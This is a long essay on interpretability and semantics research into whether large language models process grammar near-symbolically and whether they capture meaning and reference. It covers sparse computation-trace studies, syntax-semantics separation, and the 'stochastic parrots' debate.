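Their example graph, for a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer reading 100 tokens, has 5,022,103 edges. At this size, 0.1% is about 5,000 edges, 1% is about 50,000, and the January figure of 30% would be about 1.5 million.

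### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of models can't explain the difference, because both studies included OLMo2-7B, Mistral-7B and several Qwen models. The May passages were twice as long, which roughly quadruples the number of attention edges and could lower the percentages somewhat, but not from 30% to 0.1%. The biggest change was in how the researchers chose the edges.

In January they scored an edge by the size of the vector it carries, which they computed by adding up the absolute values of its components. Starting from the final prediction, they worked backwards and kept every connected edge whose score passed a fixed threshold. In May they divided each score by the total for all edges that enter the same node:

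score of edge = size of its vector / (sum of the sizes of all vectors entering the node)

Suppose edges carry vectors of sizes 10, 1 and 1 into one node, and vectors of sizes 0.1 and 0.01 into another. A fixed threshold of 0.5 keeps all three edges into the first node and drops both edges into the second, even though the vector of size 0.1 supplies most of what the second node receives. With the May formula, the largest edge scores 83% at the first node and 91% at the second, while the others score less than 10%. The new method can therefore keep the main contribution at each node and leave out the minor ones.

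The search procedure also changed. In January the researchers had varied the threshold, which determined the size of each trace. In May they fixed the number of edges in advance and repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge available until they reached that number. They tried 26 trace sizes, 17 of them at 1% of the graph or less, to examine very small traces in detail.

In the May paper, Kervadec and colleagues neither cite the January paper nor discuss the reversal. They compare their new score with several alternatives, but not with the unnormalised score from January, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. They had warned in January that a better way of finding the trace could lower the estimates of density.

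The May result should count as stronger evidence on sparsity. If a small trace reproduces a prediction, then a small part of the network is enough for it, even if many larger traces have failed, because those may contain the wrong edges. The May estimate is only an upper bound, since an even better method might find smaller traces. Both studies are weakened by setting edges to zero, which can put a network into states that never occur in normal use.

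### Sparse does not mean symbolic

Both papers say that sparse processing would make it possible to reconcile the symbolic and distributed views of language. The May result meets this condition, but the small traces don't look much like rules of grammar. The models tended to need less computation to predict more frequent words, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.45. Kervadec and colleagues infer that sparse traces are enough to encode shallow statistics such as word frequency. This agrees with the finding about outlier dimensions, though nobody has shown that the two involve the same mechanism.

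The small traces are also similar across texts. In Qwen3-14B, a fifth of the components accounted for 80% of the edges across the dataset in traces containing 0.1% of the graph. A core of components used for almost every text is too general to fit Boleda's definition of near-symbolic, as is the circuit for names that also helps to find colours.

The sparsity is also mainly in attention. Attention edges make up over 99% of all possible edges but only about half of the smallest sufficient trace. Edges through neuron layers make up about another 20% of the trace. In the example graph, these proportions would give about 2,500 of the 5 million attention edges, but about 1,000 of the 3,100 neuron-layer edges. Each neuron-layer edge contains thousands of neurons, and the method does not show whether they work in a symbolic or a distributed way.

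A more direct test would check whether predictions that depend on grammar need smaller traces than predictions that depend on conceptual meaning, as they should if Boleda's hypothesis is right. On her January slides, Boleda listed this as still to be determined and added "not looking great!". Neither paper reports the comparison. A fair comparison would have to control for frequency, because a word like "the" is both grammatical and very common, and a small trace for it could reflect either property.

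In both studies, however, the amount of computation depended on the text. Passages that needed a lot of it in one model tended to need a lot in others, with an average correlation of 0.48 in the January study and 0.52 in the May study. Models also used somewhat more computation when their next-word predictions were less certain. Grammar could still be one of the properties of the text that cause this variation.

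### Separating syntax from meaning

Marco Baroni, a co-author of the outlier and trace studies, has compared grammar and meaning in another way. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, worked mainly with DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". By averaging the vectors of sentences with the same pattern, they obtained a vector that mainly reflects syntax. Averaging a sentence's translations into six languages gave them one that mainly reflects meaning. They could then remove either kind of information from a sentence's vector *X* by subtracting the part that points in the direction of the average *S*:

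X − (X · S / |S|²) · S

Before this operation, a simple classifier identified a sentence's part-of-speech pattern 85% of the time. Removing the syntax vector reduced this to 10%, while removing the meaning vector left it at 85%. To test meaning, they checked how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three sentences closest to it. The rate was 85% at first, 66% without the meaning vector and 90% without the syntax vector.

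Syntax and meaning separated less cleanly when they compared which sentences lie near each other. Removing syntax also made paraphrases less similar, although removing meaning hardly affected the similarity of sentences with the same structure. Meaning was clearest in the middle layers, while syntax was strong throughout.

These results support half of Boleda's hypothesis, namely that models encode grammar and meaning differently. They don't show that grammar is the more symbolic of the two, because Acevedo and colleagues captured both with averages over whole vectors. The researchers also didn't intervene while the model was generating text, so they didn't test whether these encodings affect its output.

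### What 337 articles leave open

Boleda's group also reviewed how much other researchers have established about syntax in transformer models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) covers 337 articles published up to July 2025. Its first version covered 1,015 model results, and a revised version counts more than 3,000.

The coverage is uneven. Of the articles, 69% deal only with English and 91% include it. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants. Most articles study parts of speech, agreement or sentence structure, which are easy to test with existing tools. Much less work deals with the interface between syntax and semantics, such as what a pronoun can refer to or how negation affects the rest of a sentence. This gap matters for the synthesis view because language is both regular and messy at this interface, as it is in the choice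 between "is" and "are" after "a group of students".

Graichen and colleagues could compare models most directly on BLiMP, a test made up of pairs of similar sentences, one of them ungrammatical. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For example, it should give "Brett knew what many waiters find" a higher probability than "Brett knew that many waiters find". The average score was 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Median scores were above 85% for agreement but below 75% for pronoun reference, quantifiers and several other phenomena that involve meaning. The models were better at the more formal side of grammar, as one might expect if it is more regular. But these scores don't show which kind of encoding the models use, since a model could perform well with either.

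Evidence about encoding is scarcer. In the revised version, Graichen and colleagues report that 81% of the work uses only observational methods, so at most about a fifth could provide the causal evidence that Boleda needs. Most studies that look inside models report syntactic knowledge, though Graichen and colleagues note that positive findings are more likely to be published. The revised review, which Boleda co-authored, lists the existence of near-symbolic mechanisms as an open topic.

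### How she put the claim in 2026

Near the end of her January talk, Boleda said she had started from the view that LLMs are a synthesis, with syntax and semantics as the clear candidates for different kinds of encoding. She now had three reservations: models sometimes use their near-symbolic power for frequency instead of grammar, her group had "very tentatively" found no evidence of pervasive near-symbolic processing, and researchers have only a partial picture of how LLMs process syntax. The second reservation predates the May study. That study's results on sparsity weaken it but don't remove it, because the sparse traces may not be near-symbolic.

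Boleda's abstracts for two later talks differ in how firmly they state the claim. In *Why are Large Language Models so good at language?*, a keynote abstract, Boleda (2026) writes that deep learning models succeed because they natively support both regularity and messiness, and concludes that they "are thus a synthesis". The keynote was for the Leibniz MMS Days, a workshop on mathematical modelling in Frankfurt (Oder) on 2–4 March. For a talk in Zurich on 10 March, she put a question mark after the title of her paper, as she had on the last slide in January. In the abstract for that talk, she calls the synthesis a "possibility" and mentions work in her group that "poses some challenges to this view".

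CLiC-it's *Invited speakers* (2026) lists her as a keynote speaker at the Italian conference on computational linguistics in Palermo on 14–16 September. Her abstract is almost the same as the Zurich one, but its title has no question mark and it describes the group's work as "starting to probe this view". These differences are weak evidence of a change of mind, because the firmest abstract falls between two more cautious presentations and all of the abstracts are short texts for different audiences. The Palermo abstract still calls the synthesis a possibility and, like the Zurich one, leaves open how modern models use their capacity for both kinds of processing.

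## Do LLMs capture meaning on this view, or are they "stochastic parrots"?

Most of the evidence so far concerns grammar. Whether LLMs also capture meaning depends on what counts as meaning. Boleda distinguishes conceptual meaning, which is fuzzy, from reference, which is largely discrete. Her example of reference is two people named Elizabeth Blackburn. However much they have in common, someone who uses the name means one or the other, not a blend of the two.

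Boleda has good evidence that LLMs model conceptual meaning but offers none that they refer to anything. Critics who call LLMs "stochastic parrots" deny that they do either.

### Logic for reference, vectors for concepts

Boleda's distinction goes back to her earlier work on two theories of meaning. Formal semantics translates sentences into logic and relates them to things in the world. Distributional semantics represents a word as a vector, which a program computes from the contexts where people use the word. Boleda and Herbelot (2016), in *Formal Distributional Semantics*, argued that each theory is strong where the other is weak. They translate "The new postdoc has written several articles" into logic like this, with some simplification:

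∃x, y [new(postdoc(x)) ∧ article*(y) ∧ write(x, y)]

In words, there is an x who is a new postdoc, there is a y that consists of several articles, and x wrote y. The letters stand for particular things, so the sentence is true if the world contains such a postdoc and such articles. Formal semantics also explains inferences. If all postdocs are human, "a postdoc is writing" entails "a human is writing". But it does not easily capture the differences between "man", "gentleman", "chap", "lad" and "bloke", which all describe male humans.

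Distributional semantics handles such differences well because vectors can be more or less similar. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cosine(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

Boleda and Herbelot illustrate this with two-component vectors for "postdoc" (0.44, 1.94), "student" (0.71, 1.76) and "wealth" (1.77, 0.00). The cosine is 0.99 for "postdoc" and "student" but only 0.22 for "postdoc" and "wealth". (The article prints 0.37 for the second pair, which is the cosine for "student" and "wealth".) However, these vectors don't identify a particular postdoc. "The new postdoc" and "the author of the neural net paper" may be the same woman, even though the phrases describe her differently, and a colleague who knows what she wrote may not recognise her at a conference. Boleda and Herbelot therefore saw much to gain from combining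 the two theories.

Three years later, Boleda no longer thought that a theory of word meaning needed this combination. Westera and Boleda (2019), in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, cite her 2016 article as an example of the view they reject. They distinguish expression meaning, which a word or sentence has outside any particular context, from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to communicate on a particular occasion. "The red cat is chasing a mouse" normally describes two animals, but in the right context a speaker can use it to describe a red car driving behind a motorbike. They therefore argue that "words don't refer, speakers do", and that reference and truth belong to speaker meaning.

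This division also explains why reference can be discrete while word meaning is fuzzy. Speaker meaning involves one use by one person, who usually has a definite thing in mind, but a model of expression meaning has to cover countless uses by a whole community, and no definition fits them all. Westera and Boleda conclude that expression meaning is an abstraction over all these uses, which is what distributional vectors provide.

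They add that a vector for "cat" represents the concept of the word "cat", including that it is a common noun and how speakers have used it, rather than the concept of a cat, which includes fur, four legs and a tendency to meow. In their view, adding pictures of cats to the data would not change this, because the vector would still summarise occurrences of the word.

Boleda's 2019 survey of the field, *Distributional Semantics and Linguistic Theory*, likewise found that distributional models capture conceptual effects but not referential ones. For example, people sorting coloured objects into identical brown boxes may call one "the red box" because it holds the red objects, and a hearer needs to know the situation to understand them. Boleda left open whether newer neural networks, which compute a separate vector for a word in each context, could model speaker meaning.

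### What the similarity scores measure

In her 2025 position paper, Boleda draws her evidence on conceptual meaning from these newer networks. BERT gives a word a different vector in each sentence, and these vectors can be more or less similar. This lets a model represent shades of meaning without a fixed list of senses.

She also cites results on whole sentences, which compare models' scores for how similar two sentences are in meaning with people's ratings. The models' scores correlate with human ratings at 0.91 or more (1 would be a perfect match). This is close to the figure for humans, 0.93.

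These scores are good evidence that LLMs capture conceptual meaning, at least as far as similarity reflects it. But a model can have a high average correlation and still make systematic errors on a few kinds of sentences, such as those with negation. The scores also don't measure reference. "Elizabeth Blackburn gave a lecture" and "Elizabeth Blackburn gave a talk" mean nearly the same thing, and a model can rate them as similar without any information about which Elizabeth Blackburn gave the lecture, or whether anyone did.

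### The octopus and the parrot

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between linguistic forms and the intentions people use them to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages, but it has never seen the things they are about. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. The octopus manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no useful answer.

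A year later, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using statistics about how words combine, without reference to meaning.

This description makes a claim about mechanism, that LLMs recombine stored text according to statistics, and a claim about grounding, that nothing connects their words to the world or to an intention to communicate. Either could be true without the other. The octopus might work out elaborate rules of grammar and still know nothing about bears. A real parrot that said "rain" only when it was raining would have a very simple mechanism, but its word would have some connection to the weather.

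In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) argues against the claim about mechanism. Someone who knows Shakespeare's sonnets can complete "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou" with "viewest" from memory, but an LLM can memorise only a small fraction of its training data because of its size. It needs another way to predict the rest, and Søgaard thinks this requires semantics. Limited memory does force a model to generalise, but this doesn't establish that it needs semantics, since some of what it learns could be grammar or word frequency instead of meaning.

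The prediction in the bear example also looks wrong now. LLMs give detailed advice on improvised tools and on many situations that no text describes exactly. Bender and Koller could reply that the models were trained on far more text than the octopus had, including a great deal about bears and sticks. They could also keep their definition of meaning, because a useful answer doesn't prove that the system intended to communicate anything.

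### Where Boleda's evidence bears on the charge

A limited search found no direct statement by Boleda about stochastic parrots, and her position paper cites neither of these critiques. Her view of the charge therefore has to be inferred.

Her evidence counts against the claim about mechanism, at least in its simple form. The attention head that passes on a subject's grammatical number does so in many different sentences and in two languages, which stitching together stored phrases would not explain. The model learned this from statistics too, so the disagreement is about whether the statistics it learns include abstract structure, as they do in this case. But her group also found dimensions that push models towards frequent words such as "the", which is much closer to what the critics had in mind.

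Whether LLMs are grounded remains an open question. Boleda argues that reference is largely discrete and that LLMs are capable of near-discrete processing, but it doesn't follow that they refer to anything. A model might perfectly distinguish the two Elizabeth Blackburns, representing their careers and birthplaces separately, and a critic could still deny that any of its vectors is about a person.

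Her 2019 paper with Westera predates both critiques and deals with word vectors, not LLMs, but it helps show where the two sides disagree. A model can in principle learn expression meaning from text if that meaning is an abstraction over uses. But if only speakers refer, an LLM refers only if it counts as a speaker, with intentions of its own. Bender and Koller could accept the second point but would reject the first, because they hold that there is no meaning without communicative intent. So the two sides disagree partly about the word "meaning". Boleda's experiments don't address the further question of whether LLMs have communicative intentions.

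### Can a language model refer?

Søgaard similarly distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns their relation to the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière use "relational grounding" for the idea that a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to other words, and they connect this idea with distributional semantics. Boleda's evidence on conceptual meaning likewise concerns relations within language rather than reference to the world.

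Søgaard finds five positions in the literature and adds his own.

| Position | Do LLMs have inferential semantics? | Do they have referential semantics? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Structural similarity | Yes | Yes, because their representations are organised like the world |
| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes, because their words come from people who referred to things |
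| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes, through both structure and chains |

Those who argue that LLMs have only syntax point out that they are trained to predict forms, and that nothing maps the numbers inside them to things in the world. Søgaard replies that this rules out semantics only if syntax can never give rise to it, which he considers an empirical question. LLMs do very well at recognising synonyms, analogies and entailments between sentences. He suspects that people who say LLMs have no semantics really mean that they lack reference.

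That would move these critics to "inference only", the position Piantadosi and Felix Hill took in a 2022 paper. They point out that many meaningful words have no discernible referent, so a system could know a lot about meaning without referring to anything. This is a good reason not to require reference for all meaning, but it applies less well to names such as "Elizabeth Blackburn", because understanding a name is mostly knowing who the speaker means.

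Defenders of structural similarity argue that a model can learn what words refer to from the relations between them. The distances from the vector for "dog" to the vectors for "wolf" and "spoon" may match how dogs, wolves and spoons are related in the world, even though the vector for "dog" has nothing in common with a dog. Researchers have used such patterns to align the vector spaces of two languages and extract a bilingual dictionary without any example translations. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax and inferential relations.

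The dictionary seems weak evidence for this, because matching English with German in this way uses only relations between words within each language. Alignment with computer vision models is stronger evidence, since those models learn from images of things. Even so, Søgaard claims empirical support only for what he calls weak reference, a relation to some representation of the world. He adds that people generally have no direct access to the world either.

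Supporters of communicative chains think a name's reference comes from outside the model, through the people who have used the name. A man is called James because someone once gave him the name and others picked it up, whether or not he fits any description. An LLM likewise gets "Elizabeth Blackburn" from texts by people who were referring to her. This is one answer to the argument that LLM output is meaningless because LLMs lack intentions. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, whom Søgaard quotes, hold that new text from an LLM can be "derivatively meaningful" because the model takes its words from meaningful text and combines them in ways that are sensitive to what makes text intelligible.

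But a photocopied letter also has derivative meaning, and nobody thinks the photocopier refers to anyone. In Saul Kripke's account of such chains, a person who picks up a name must also intend to use it for the same individual as the person they heard it from. If this condition applies to LLMs, we again need to ask whether they have intentions. Søgaard himself worries that a purely external account may be too permissive, and that it ignores how a model's random starting weights influence what it learns.

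On the "chatbots only" position, which Søgaard attributes to Patrick Butlin and to Mollo and Millière, a chain of text is not enough for a model's words to refer. Human feedback during training is also needed, because it makes a chatbot part of an exchange with people who use words for things. Søgaard objects that a model might already be so good that the feedback changes none of its weights. Copies of the model from before and after the feedback would then be identical, yet only the later one would refer. He finds this absurd, but a defender can accept it, since two physically identical banknotes can also differ in whether they are genuine, depending on who printed them.

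Søgaard combines the internal and external accounts. He thinks a model's internal structure is the natural way to fix the reference of colour words, while communicative chains are more natural for proper names. If he is right, Boleda's example is one of the hardest to investigate with her methods. Interpretability research could show whether a model distinguishes the two Elizabeth Blackburns, but which of them the name refers to would depend partly on the history of its use, which lies outside the network.
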